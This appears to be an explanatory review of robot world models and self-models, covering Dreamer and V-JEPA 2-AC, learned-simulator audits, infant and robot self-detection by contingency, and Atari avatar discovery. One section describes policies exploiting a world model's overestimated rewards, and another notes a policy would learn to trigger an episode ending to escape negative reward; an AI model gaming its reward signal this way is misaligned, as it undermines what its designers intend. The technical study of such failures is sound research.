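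The robot rolled onto its feet within five minutes and stood up about 20 minutes later. After about an hour, it was walking forward with a pronking gait, in which all four legs push off together. The team then knocked it over repeatedly with a large pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. These times come from a single training run, and the team had to intervene whenever the robot reached the edge of the training area, though they did not change its posture.

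The team's hand-written reward strongly influenced the order in which the robot learned. One part rewards being upright, three reward holding the hips, shoulders and knees in a standing pose, and the last rewards moving forward. Each part counts only while all the earlier ones score at least 0.7. A robot standing still in the right pose gets about 9 points, and one walking straight ahead at 0.3 m/s gets the maximum of 14.

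Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that learns without a world model, only got the robot to roll over. But a world model isn't necessary for learning this fast. *A new method rapidly trains robots in the real world*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an approach without one that had the same type of robot walking in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including mulch and a foam mattress. DayDreamer needed 3.6 times as many examples, although its hour of training included learning to roll over and stand up.

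### How Dreamer learns

DayDreamer runs an algorithm called Dreamer on real robots. The program repeats these steps while the robot moves:

1. An encoder network compresses the current sensor readings into a short code, z. For the A1, the readings are motor angles, orientation and angular velocity.
2. A second network keeps a running summary, h, of the past codes and actions. From h alone, it predicts the next code before the next reading arrives.
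3. Further networks use h and z to predict the reward and to reconstruct the sensor readings.
4. Starting from recorded moments, the program runs the model forward on its own predictions for 16 steps, with the policy choosing the actions. It does this for thousands of sequences at once.
5. A critic network estimates the total future reward from each predicted state. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to high totals.

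The A1 acts 20 times a second, so 16 steps cover only 0.8 seconds. The critic's estimate stands in for everything after that.

DreamerV3, the third version of the algorithm, adds a prediction of whether the episode continues. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, and the flag c is 1 while it continues and 0 when it ends. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train the model by minimizing

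total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

For a reading x, a reward r and a flag c, the three terms are

prediction loss = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q(z | h, x)) ‖ p(z | h)])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ sg(p(z | h))])

The prediction loss is large when the model gives a low probability to what happened. If it gives a 90% chance that the episode continues and the episode does continue, that part of the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it had given a 10% chance, that part would be about 2.3.

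The other two terms compare q, the encoder's distribution over codes given the reading, with p, the distribution predicted from the summary alone. KL measures the gap between them and is zero when they match. The label sg (for "stop gradient") marks the side that training leaves unchanged. The dynamics loss moves the prediction toward the encoder's code, while the representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, makes the code easier to predict. An encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by discarding all information about the reading, so max(1, ...) turns both terms off once the gap is small.

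The policy then learns to maximize the return R, which the program calculates backward from the last predicted step:

R now = r + 0.997 × c × [(1 − λ) × critic's estimate + λ × R at the next step]

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the program relies on the critic. When c is 0, only the current reward remains.

### Larger models and models trained on video

The *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), reports that the algorithm beat specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. The algorithm still has trouble with bodies that have many joints. *DreamMimic* (2026) notes that agents of this type struggle on humanoid tasks that rely on camera images.

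Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings, 2,541 hours of people playing, without playing the game itself during training. In 60-minute test games, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest rival system tested, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Learning from recordings suits robots because a half-trained policy can damage the machine it runs on.

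A planner can also work without a trained policy. V-JEPA 2-AC, from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), builds on a network trained on ordinary video. It adds a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings that include the arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, the program samples 800 candidate actions, keeps the ones whose predicted outcomes come closest to the goal, and samples again around those, repeating the process ten times. It then carries out the best action and replans. Each action takes about 16 seconds to compute.

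In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A policy trained to imitate recorded movements succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Each figure comes from 20 trials. For these tasks, the program also received pictures of two intermediate stages.

V-JEPA 2-AC is given part of its self-model. Its inputs include the gripper's measured position and orientation relative to the arm's base, and the team defined an action as the change in these measurements. The gripper's next position is therefore the current one plus the action, so the network doesn't have to learn to predict it. The network still has to predict how the scene will change, which requires inferring which way a command will move the gripper in the image. When the base is out of view, the image doesn't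 contain enough information to determine that direction. The predictions then go wrong, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. This is another lack of identifiability, here caused by missing information about the robot's own body.

### Where the body sits in the model

Dreamer's losses don't separate the robot from its surroundings. All of the A1's readings describe its own body, so the model captures the ground only through its effect on the legs. Wu and colleagues also trained a robot arm to sort balls between two bins. They combined its joint angles and a camera image into a single code, so that code had to represent both the arm and the balls.

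The model can also represent parts of the robot's state that no single sensor reading shows. Wu and colleagues' wheeled robot looks the same from both ends, and its only input was a camera view from above, so the program had to infer which way the robot was facing from how it had moved. In two hours, the program learned to get the robot to its goal.

A robot's body responds to actions more directly than the objects around it do, such as a ball that moves only if the gripper reaches it. In simulated recordings of a four-legged ANYmal D, which Singh (2026) analyzed in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, joint angles followed the commands by 80 milliseconds.

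Researchers can check what a learned code contains by training a probe, a small separate model, to read a quantity from the code. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) did this for Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. Its world model learns from images and actions, and its loss has no term specific to the agent. The simplest type of probe still recovered the agent's position about as well as the block's, with correlations of 0.974 and 0.986, where 1 is perfect.

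A different training rule changes this balance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, added an inverse model, which has to recover the action from the change in the code:

loss = (predicted next code − actual next code)² + 10 × (recovered action − actual action)²

The second term rewards codes that change differently for different actions. Zhang and colleagues trained LeWorldModel and their own model and compared what simple probes could read from each:

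| Task and quantity | LeWorldModel (correlation) | Delta-JEPA (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T: agent's position | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Push-T: block's position | 0.979 | 0.929 |
| Robot arm moving a cube: gripper's position | 0.739 | 0.997 |
| Robot arm moving a cube: cube's position | 0.765 | 0.983 |
| Two-joint arm: fingertip's position | 0.869 | 0.777 |

In Push-T, the agent became easier to read and the block harder, as one would expect if the rule mainly captures whatever an action moves directly. A more flexible probe still recovered the block with a correlation of 0.994, so the information was there but harder to read. In the cube task, both the agent and the cube became easier to read, but the two-joint arm's fingertip became harder, so the rule doesn't reliably pick out the body. Planning succeeded more often with Delta-JEPA on all three tasks. The success rate rose from 84.5%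 to 89.1% on Push-T and from 64.1% to 79.3% with the cube, but only from 79.9% to 81.3% on the two-joint arm.

Some models are designed to separate the robot from its surroundings. *Know Thyself* (2021) splits a visual model into one part that predicts the robot and another that predicts the rest of the scene. The second part can then be reused with a robot that looks and moves very differently. *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (2023) trains part of a learned representation to reproduce a mask of the robot's pixels, so another program has to find the robot in the image first.

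### Policies that exploit the model's errors

Training a policy inside a model favors actions with a high predicted reward, and a prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Suppose that 100 gaits would each carry a robot 20 cm, and that the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 12 cm too high on average, and the program will pick that gait. With 10,000 gaits, the highest prediction will be about 19 cm too high, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse. Researchers call this problem model exploitation.

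Errors can grow over longer predictions because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step multiplied an error by 1.05, it would be more than 130 times larger after 100 steps. Singh's audit measured how misleading one-step tests can be for the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts 45 numbers describing the ANYmal's motion, none of which come from a camera. With 30% of its weights removed, a network kept 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead, but only 39% at 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. Networks trained on their own eight-step predictions did worse one step ahead than networks trained on single steps, but much better over long sequences.

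One remedy for exploitation is to use an ensemble of networks. If five networks make independent errors, averaging their predictions cuts the overestimate in the example above from 12 cm to less than 6 cm. PETS, a planning method that Chua and co-workers published in 2018, runs each candidate plan through several networks and averages the predicted rewards, so a plan scores poorly if only one network predicts a high reward for it. A follow-up to the Robotic World Model subtracts the disagreement among five predictions from the reward, which steers the policy away from movements that are rare in the model's training data.

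Like the starfish robot's candidate bodies, the five predictors can all make the same mistake. Singh found that disagreement among them ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but badly understated their size. Only 4.6% of the true outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. The predictors are separate outputs of a single shared network, which tends to reduce their disagreement.

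Other defenses limit what the policy can affect. Wu and colleagues don't let policy training change the world model, because the model would then learn overly optimistic predictions. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner considers only movements of up to about 13 cm, since the training data has few larger ones. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues trained the policy on recordings of successful play but trained the model's predictions on a uniform sample, so that the model wouldn't learn that attempts usually succeed.

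### When the body changes

A push doesn't change the robot's body, but if the robot lost a leg, its model would keep predicting the motion of a four-legged robot until it had learned from enough new data. DayDreamer didn't test an injury. The closest case was a robot arm that had trained after dark. Its performance collapsed when sunlight fell on the scene, and it needed about five hours of further training to recover, compared with ten for the original learning.

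Old data would make it harder for the robot to adapt to an injury. Dreamer trains on stored experience, and after an hour of walking nearly all of it would come from the intact body. The sensor readings aren't labeled by body, so the running summary h would have to capture the difference from how the joints had just responded to commands. Rapid Motor Adaptation relies on the same kind of evidence, but its policy was trained with many different loads and surfaces.

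Nagabandi, Clavera and co-workers (2019) trained a world model for a small six-legged robot on varied conditions. They chose its starting weights so that, when conditions changed, a brief update on the last few moments of motion would make it accurate again. The real robot adapted to a missing leg while it was running. A robot can also choose among stored gaits after damage, as Grillotti and colleagues did with URSA.

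Updating a model can also make it worse for training policies, even when its predictions improve. Singh took the published Robotic World Model, whose policies could walk, and trained 18 copies of it a little further on data from a different physics simulator. All 18 then predicted motion in that simulator better, both one and eight steps ahead. But when Singh trained policies inside the copies and tested them in that same simulator, the policies from 13 of the copies failed. Twenty updates at the original learning rate were enough to cause this. Policies also fell or stood still when Singh trained them in models built from scratch, including one that was more accurate than the published model one step ahead.

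Exploitation could explain this, but so could the limited training data. Singh's from-scratch models learned from at most 200 seconds of a single trotting gait on flat ground, about 0.1% of the data used in the original study, and a policy in training tries many movements that such a recording doesn't contain. The tests, all in simulation, do show that a lower prediction error isn't enough to tell whether a robot has relearned its body. A real robot would also have to gather the new data without falling. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which adapts the policies of legged robots inside learned models, leaves safe data collection to future work.

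### What the model takes as given

Dreamer's model takes the action as a free input, which the policy supplies during practice. The critic estimates future reward under the current policy. Practice is meant to improve that policy, but neither the model nor the critic predicts how it will change. On the A1, a separate process did the training while the robot walked, and the model does not represent that process either.

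Dreamer 4 makes this division explicit, even though its policy and world model share one large network. The part that receives the task and chooses the actions can read the rest of the network, but the rest cannot read it, so the policy can influence the predictions only through its actions. Without this restriction, the model could learn from the recordings that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, whatever the player does.

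DreamerV3 predicts a flag for whether an episode continues, which is the closest it comes to predicting its own end. It learns this flag from endings that the experimenter defines. For example, Wu and colleagues ended their wheeled robot's episodes after 100 steps, although nothing had happened to the robot. DayDreamer's published equations have no such flag, and the A1 trained without resets, so a fall was another state that the robot could get up from.

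In the Robotic World Model, a separate network predicts falls. It was trained only on recorded states, never on the model's own predictions, and its labels determine what counts as a fall during practice. The published recording that Singh studied contains no falls, and its column for the end of an episode is zero throughout, even where one episode stops and another begins. A network trained on that file alone therefore has no labeled example of an episode ending.

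Whether a policy avoids a predicted ending depends on the reward. The A1's reward is positive when it stands, so it would lose future reward if an ending occurred. The wheeled robot's reward is minus its distance from the goal. If it stayed at its average distance of 0.15 times the size of its area, DreamerV3's formula would put its total future reward at −0.15 / 0.003 = −50. An ending would make that total 0, so a policy that could bring about an ending would learn to do so.

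## Robots that work out which moving body is their own

Dreamer's world model does not identify which moving object in view is the robot, and the arms that learned their shape from cameras were usually alone in the scene. Human infants have to tell their own bodies apart from those of the people around them, and engineers have borrowed from research on how infants do this.

### Infants and their own legs

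*Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception* (Bahrick and Watson, 1985) reports an experiment in which 20 five-month-old infants sat in front of two television screens for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs in the same yellow booties. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other infant's legs, where 50% would mean no preference.

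The infants could have done this by looking down at their legs and comparing them with the screens. So the experimenters hid the legs under a large bib, and 20 more infants still spent 66% of their looking time on the other infant. In a third experiment, both screens showed the infant's own legs, one live and one recorded a few minutes earlier, so clothing and leg shape no longer differed. The infants spent 69% of their looking time on the recording. The remaining cue was whether the legs on the screen moved when the infant felt its own legs move. Psychologists call this regular timing between an action and a perceived effect temporal contingency.

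Three-month-olds gave a less clear result. On average, the 29 infants looked at the other infant 47% of the time, which is no different from chance, but only three divided their looking roughly evenly. Fourteen mostly watched their own legs and twelve mostly watched the other infant's. Bahrick and Watson suggest that interest may be shifting from self to others at about this age, though a habit of looking to one side could produce the same split.

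John Watson's explanation was that infants identify their own bodies by perfect contingency and other people by imperfect contingency. A mother, for example, smiles back, but in her own way and at her own time. As Beier and Carey (2013) describe the idea, infants from four months on prefer high but imperfect contingency, which steers them toward people. The experiments fit this idea only loosely, because the recorded legs had no connection to what the infants were doing.

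*Discrimination Between Real-Time and Delayed Visual Feedback of Self-Performed Leg Movements* compared a live view of an infant's legs with one delayed by three seconds. Only the 9-month-olds clearly preferred the delayed view, which suggests that infants begin to use timing reliably late in their first year.

Spatial layout is also a cue, alongside timing. In *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements*, Rochat and Morgan (1995) showed 60 infants aged three to five months two live images of their own legs with identical timing but different spatial layouts. The infants looked longer at a view that swapped left and right, and kicked more while watching it.

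### An arm that learns its own delay

Watson split contingency into two probabilities, and *Contingency and Its 2 Indexes Within Conditional-Probability Analysis* describes them as running forward and backward in time. The forward index is the probability that the effect follows the action, and the backward index is the probability that the action preceded the effect. For a thing that a robot can see, they become

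forward index = movements at the right delay after a command / all commands

backward index = movements at the right delay after a command / all movements of that thing

Suppose a robot gives two commands, and a flag in view moves four times, twice at the right delay. The flag's forward index is 2/2 = 1, a perfect match by that measure alone. Its backward index is only 2/4 = 0.5, because half of its movements did not follow a command at the right delay. A person who copies one command in ten and otherwise sits still has a high backward index and a low forward one.

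Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, built a robot arm that uses both. (The paper calls them necessity and sufficiency, but swaps the two names between its description and its formulas.) The arm had six colored markers and moved three joints in a vertical plane in front of a camera. Before its program could calculate either index, it had to learn what the right delay was:

1. The arm moves to randomly chosen postures, 500 in all, over about 45 minutes.
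2. Whenever a marker starts to move, the program adds the time since the last command to a histogram.
3. The program discards every bar of the histogram that is less than half as high as the tallest, and averages the rest.

This gave a delay of about 1.03 seconds, which was long because the arm's controller was slow. The estimate hardly changed when a second arm moved independently in the same picture, since the second arm's movements spread almost evenly over the histogram. Stoytchev had only one robot arm and made the second by pasting a flipped recording into the video.

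The program then counts a movement as contingent if its delay is within 25% of the learned one, between 0.78 and 1.29 seconds. Stoytchev took the idea of a proportional tolerance from research on how animals judge time. The program labels a marker "self" if both of its indices exceed 0.75.

The shoulder markers failed this test at first. They move only when the shoulder joint does, which happens in four of the seven possible combinations of moving joints, so even a perfect marker on the shoulder would score only about 0.57 on the forward index. Stoytchev had the program calculate that index separately for each combination and use the highest value. With this change, it labeled every marker correctly in three scenes:

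| What else was in view | Arm's own markers: forward / backward | Other markers: forward / backward |
|---|---|---|
| A second arm moving independently | at least 0.94 / 0.91 | at most 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Markers fixed to the wall | at least 0.98 / 0.84 | at most 0.19 / 0.18 |
| A second arm copying the first 0.66 s later | at least 0.94 / 0.91 | at most 0.06 / 0.01 |

The copying arm was the easiest to reject because its markers moved about 1.7 seconds after each command, which was always too late. But the program could reject that arm only because the program already had the right delay. When it had to learn the delay with the copying arm in view, it averaged the two arms' delays and got 1.36 seconds. A 25% tolerance around that value runs from about 1.02 to 1.70 seconds, which puts the robot's own movements at one edge and the copying arm's at the other. Stoytchev considers this case too unlikely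 to matter, because nobody would copy a robot continuously for 45 minutes.

In a last experiment, a television in the scene showed live video of the arm from another camera. After Stoytchev had the program ignore the periods when a marker was outside the television picture, it labeled five of the six markers on the screen as "self". The sixth, a yellow one, was hard to track because it looked much like the wall behind it on the screen.

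### Three explanations for everything that moves

A robot that uses a fixed time window to recognize its own motion can mistake a quick person's motion for its own. Nico, a humanoid upper body at Yale University with the proportions of a one-year-old, used such a window in Gold and Scassellati (2005), *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*. When a volunteer shook a hand as soon as Nico moved, the program labeled part of the volunteer's hand as Nico's in 15 of 44 trials.

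Two years later, Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, gave Nico a program that compares three explanations for each thing it sees and updates them about nine times a second. Each explanation is a small model of when the thing should move:

- An inanimate thing seems to move with a small fixed probability, because of camera noise or because somebody dropped it.
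- Nico's own body moves with one probability when Nico's motor is on and another when it is off.
- Another agent follows the same two probabilities, but its motors are hidden, so the program has to infer whether they are on.

The third model is a copy of the self-model. The program assumes that people start and stop moving roughly as Nico does, which is wrong in detail but good enough here.

Nico learned the probabilities by watching its arm for four minutes, making a one-second sweep about every five seconds. All three began at 0.5, a deliberately bad guess. Nobody told the program which thing in view was the arm, so it weighted each observation by its current estimate that the thing was "self" and improved the estimate and the probabilities together. It did this while students walked past in the hall. The results were close to

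P(motion | motor on) = 0.73

P(motion | motor off) = 0.11

P(motion | inanimate) = 0.02

Suppose that over three moments Nico's motor is on, off and on again, and a thing in view moves, stays still and moves. The two simpler explanations score

self: 0.73 × (1 − 0.11) × 0.73 ≈ 0.474

inanimate: 0.02 × (1 − 0.02) × 0.02 ≈ 0.0004

Gold and Scassellati gave "inanimate" a prior probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, since most things in a room aren't alive. Multiplying by the priors leaves "self" ahead by about 150 to 1.

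The other agent is harder to rule out. If its hidden motors are as likely to be on as off at each moment, it moves with probability 0.42, the average of 0.73 and 0.11. Its score is 0.42 × 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.10, so the score for "self" is less than 5 times as high. After ten moments in which the movement matches Nico's motor, five with the motor on and five with it off, the score for "self" would be about 135 times as high. The real program also takes into account that a moving agent tends to keep moving, so much of its evidence comes from the moments when Nico's motor starts or stops.

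Gold and Scassellati then held the learned values constant and put a mirror in front of Nico. The program classified the reflected arm as "self" after one complete movement and kept that classification. It was also shown Gold for two minutes as he sat still, drank from a bottle and juggled, and it classified him as another agent. All 20 runs of the experiment, including the four minutes of learning, gave the same results. According to Stoytchev, a later study found that the method still worked when a person mimicked Nico.

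### Matching a posture to an outline

Nico's program uses only whether something is moving, but the 2026 humanoid system of Chen and colleagues uses posture, so a single picture can be enough. A fixed camera films their robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, alongside a person or another robot, and standard software cuts out the two outlines without labeling them. One network turns the robot's joint angles and heading into a short list of numbers. Another does the same for each outline, and the program picks the outline whose list is more similar to the robot's.

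The training has no labels to learn from. It relies on the fact that one of the two outlines in the current picture must fit the current joint angles, while outlines from other moments probably don't. For each picture, the program blends the two outlines' lists into one, giving almost all the weight to the better match. It then adjusts both networks to reduce

loss = −ln [ e^(s / 0.01) / sum of e^(s′ / 0.01) over 32 pictures ]

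where s is the similarity between the joint readings and the blend from the same moment, and s′ is their similarity to the blend from each picture in the batch, including the right one. This is contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The other body moves independently of the robot's joints, so favoring its outline doesn't lower the loss for long.

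The weighting has to strongly favor the closest matches. An outline with similarity s gets a weight proportional to e^(s / 0.003), so one with similarity 0.90 gets 28 times the weight of one with 0.89. When Chen and colleagues replaced 0.003 with 0.3, which would give those two outlines nearly equal weight, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 68.8%.

They compared the method with a version that averages the two outlines equally, and with general models that take images and text. The general models received the scene and the joint angles but were not trained on the task. Guessing would score 50%.

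| Method | Robot and person (real) | Two identical robots (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Equal averaging | 75.1% | 95.8% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.9% | 51.3% |

The scenes with identical robots are the better test, because a network could pass the others by learning what a robot looks like. LLaVA may have relied on appearance, since its score fell from 77% to chance when both bodies were robots. GPT-5.5 scored below chance on scenes where one outline was a person's, so the way the question was posed probably also lowered the models' scores. The comparison shows that these models didn't match joint angles to bodies without being trained to, but it doesn't test how well they could learn to.

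### What a wrong label does to the body model

The chosen outlines then train the network that predicts the space the robot's body fills. Chen and colleagues measured how much depends on choosing correctly by swapping a share of the robot's outlines for the other body's and training the network again. They scored the result by its overlap with the true outline, where 1 is perfect:

| Correct outlines in training | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
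|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.107 | 0.522 | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.867 | 0.902 |

The outlines the robot picked for itself also gave 0.902. When some outlines in the data were wrong, the model added faint traces of a body where the other agent had stood. With more wrong outlines, the boundary between the robot and the other agent broke down.

The drop in overlap score from 0.522 to 0.107 overstates how much worse the model got. Training on squared error pushes the network toward the average of its labels, so a point inside the body gets a value of about 0.6 if 60% of the outlines are right and about 0.5 if half are. The overlap score counts a point as body only if its value is above 0.5. With half the outlines right, much of the body probably fell just below that cutoff, while the average squared error rose only from 0.019 to 0.028. But a planner that checks for collisions also needs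 a cutoff, so a model like this would be no use to it.

With its own labels, the real robot reached a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. Coming within 10 cm was enough to light the lamp. The robot reached the lamp through a round hole in a board in 10 of 14 setups.

### A twin that moves in step

In all of these tests, the other bodies moved independently or with a delay. Two identical robots running the same routine from the same clock would instead take the same posture at the same moment.

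The twin's arm moves exactly when Nico's motor is on, so in the example above it scores 0.474 as "self", the same as Nico's own arm, and the program labels both arms as Nico's. Stoytchev's program would do the same. The same thing happened with the mirror and the television, because a live image of a body moves in step with it. The program can't distinguish a reflection from a twin, so it mislabels the twin's arm for the same reason that it correctly labels Nico's reflection.

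The humanoid's program has to choose one outline. If the twin stands beside the robot and faces the same way, the two outlines have nearly the same shape, and the program removes differences in position and size before comparing them. Its choice would be little better than chance. Chen and colleagues didn't test this case; they paired their simulated robots at random, so the two postures were unrelated.

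A twin that faces another way has a different outline, and because heading is one of the program's inputs, it can help the network tell the two apart if the network has already learned from scenes with independent bodies. If the twin had moved in step with the robot all through training, its outline would depend on the robot's joint angles as regularly as the robot's own outline does, and the loss would reward a match with either one. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, just as the one-joint arm's program learns nothing about the arm's length from more readings at 90 degrees. The robot's position would distinguish the two, but the designers supply it to the network that learns the body's shape and not to the one that picks the outline.

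The robot can tell its own body from the twin's when something happens to only one of them, for instance when a box blocks the robot's arm but not the twin's. Touch could also help. Stoytchev mentions work on "double touch", in which a robot feels contact at two places when it touches its own body but at only one when it touches anything else. The humanoid in *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, by Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng, has artificial skin that senses movement and contact. Its program classifies something as a usable object only if the arm moves, the skin registers contact and the thing moves in view, which helps to distinguish real objects from visual artifacts.

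Nico and the G1 don't look for such events, but they could use a method like the starfish robot's. Its program chose the actions for which its candidate bodies' predicted results differed most. Similarly, a program with two candidate bodies could look for the action most likely to make them behave differently, such as reaching toward an obstacle that only one of them would hit.

### The mirror test and self-awareness

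Lipson told Columbia Engineering in 2022 that self-modeling is "a primitive form of self-awareness", and that an accurate self-model helps a robot, an animal or a person make better decisions. Results from robots that plan with their self-models support the second claim well. The first depends on how self-awareness is defined. If it only requires a model of one's own body that improves one's actions, then the program that stores the length of the one-joint arm is slightly self-aware, but few people mean this when they ask whether a machine is self-aware.

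The mirror test seems to require more. In Gordon Gallup's 1970 experiment, chimpanzees lived with a mirror for ten days. Experimenters then put red dye on an eyebrow and an ear of each animal while it was unconscious. Once awake, the chimpanzees used the mirror to reach for the marks on their own heads. Few other species pass the test. Gallup argued that passing requires some understanding of how one appears to others, while the psychologist Robert Mitchell argued that matching felt movement to seen movement is enough.

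Gold and Scassellati present Nico as support for Mitchell. Nico recognized its reflection using three probabilities and no social understanding, so they suggest that the mirror test may measure only how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. They acknowledge that Nico didn't take the full test. It never learned what it looks like, so it couldn't notice a mark, and it couldn't work out where on its body a spot in the mirror would be. They think these abilities would be easy to add, and note that trained pigeons have used mirrors to find blue dots on their own bodies.

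Nico shows that a machine can do the matching part without self-awareness. The difference in speed is a reason to doubt that chimpanzees do it the same way. Nico needed four minutes, while chimpanzees typically need a few days with a mirror before they stop treating the reflection as another animal, and children take nearly two years. Gold and Scassellati suggest that animals learn richer models, which take longer to learn and also predict where the body should appear, so a mirror image looks wrong to them at first.

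Stoytchev calls what his robot arm does "self-detection" and reserves "self-recognition" for an ability that requires a much more detailed representation of the body. Bahrick and Watson were just as careful about their 5-month-olds, who may have perceived the legs on the live screen as their own or may only have noticed that those legs moved when they kicked. The looking times are consistent with either explanation.

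## Finding what an agent controls, in games and in unlabeled video

A program that plays a video game has much the same problem as Nico. It sends joystick commands and receives a screen of moving shapes, one of which, the player's avatar, moves on command. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, showed how a program can find the parts of the screen it controls. They took the term "contingency awareness" from infant research by John Watson and others.

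### Pixels that depend on the next action

Bellemare and colleagues define the contingent region as the set of pixels whose color in the next frame depends on the player's choice of action:

contingent region = all pixels p for which color(p after action a) ≠ color(p after action b), for some pair of actions a and b

In the game Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road. The cars move the same way whether the player pushes the joystick up or down, so the choice of action affects the chicken's pixels but not the cars'.

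To apply this definition directly, a program needs the outcomes of the actions it didn't take. An Atari emulator, software that imitates the console, makes this possible because the program can save the game, try one action, reload, and try the next. A robot can't reload the world, so Bellemare and colleagues also tested a version that never reloads. It learns to predict, for each action, how likely each pixel is to change color, and it counts a pixel as contingent if the predictions for two actions differ by more than a threshold. The best threshold was 0.1 for Space Invaders and 10 for Beam Rider, so the single value they chose, 4.0, worked poorly for some games.

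In both versions, the program then trained a simple classifier to recognize contingent pixels from the colors around them. The classifier was right about 96.9% of pixels with reloading and 91.9% without. The average error rates imply that only about 2% of pixels were contingent, so a classifier that marked no pixels would have scored about as well. Only 40% of the pixels marked by the version with reloading were contingent. But the team needed only the avatar's rough position, and this version found the region around the avatar in every game that had an avatar.

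Giving a learning program the avatar's position helped in more games than it hurt. The program estimates its future score from the colors in each part of the screen. It can then learn separate estimates for each of 100 positions of the avatar, so a car in the third lane counts for more when the avatar, a chicken, is next to it. On 46 games not used for tuning, the score rose significantly in 17 and fell in 7. With a different set of color features, it rose in 22 and fell in 6.

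The contingent region includes things outside the avatar's body, such as bullets the avatar has fired. In Asterix it also included the icons showing the remaining lives, which disrupted the tracking. In side-scrolling and first-person games, large parts of the screen change with every action, so the method has no single figure to track. A robot with a camera on its head would have the same problem.

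### Locating the avatar with an inverse model

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found the avatar with an inverse model that works on pairs of consecutive frames. Their network divides the screen into a grid of 9 by 9 cells. For each cell, it computes a score for every possible action and a weight, and the weights of all cells add up to 1:

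P(action) = softmax( sum over cells of weight × scores )

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Cells full of traffic contain no information about what the player did, so training shifts the weight toward the cell with the chicken. The program takes the cell with the largest weight as its own position. This estimate was typically off by one or two cells, and the error rose briefly when the avatar entered a new room.

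Some frames don't reveal the action. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the joystick has no effect in the middle of a jump, so Choi and colleagues added a term to the loss that spreads the weight evenly when the network can't predict the action.

The program uses the avatar's position to explore, which is the main difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge because a player who moves at random almost never scores. It receives a bonus of 1/√n for reaching a situation for the nth time, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. A situation consists of the avatar's position, the room, and the points collected so far. After 100 million steps, a standard learning algorithm averaged 13 points without the bonus and 6,635 with it.

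As a control, Choi and colleagues read the true position and room from the console's memory. The agent then scored 6,600 points, so errors in the learned position did not lower the score in that game. They did lower it in Private Eye, where the score was 5,316 with the learned information and 24,296 with the true values.

With a stronger algorithm and 500 million steps, the program reached 11,618 points in Montezuma's Revenge, then a record for a program that used no human demonstrations or hidden game data. Random network distillation, another exploration method from the same time, did about as well, so locating the avatar was not the only good approach. In 2020, Badia and co-workers published Agent57, a program that outperformed the human benchmark on Atari games.

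### What the agent influences and what goes on without it

Both methods find a place on the screen, but an agent needs to know more than where it is. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, use a more general description. They split the state of the world into a controllable part s and an exogenous part e, which evolves regardless of what the agent does:

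p(next s, next e | s, e, action) = p(next s | s, action) × p(next e | e)

The controllable part, s, includes anything that affects what the agent can do, such as a box that blocks a robot arm, even though the box's pixels may never be in the contingent region. A television playing in the background belongs to e.

Separating what an agent controls from the rest of its observations can greatly reduce how much a model has to learn. Lamb and colleagues give the example of the video game Link's Awakening, which took up 8 MB in 1993 and 5.8 GB in its 2019 remake, with similar gameplay. Nearly all of the extra data describes how the game looks. A world model like Dreamer's, which has to reconstruct its sensor readings, would use most of its capacity on those visual details.

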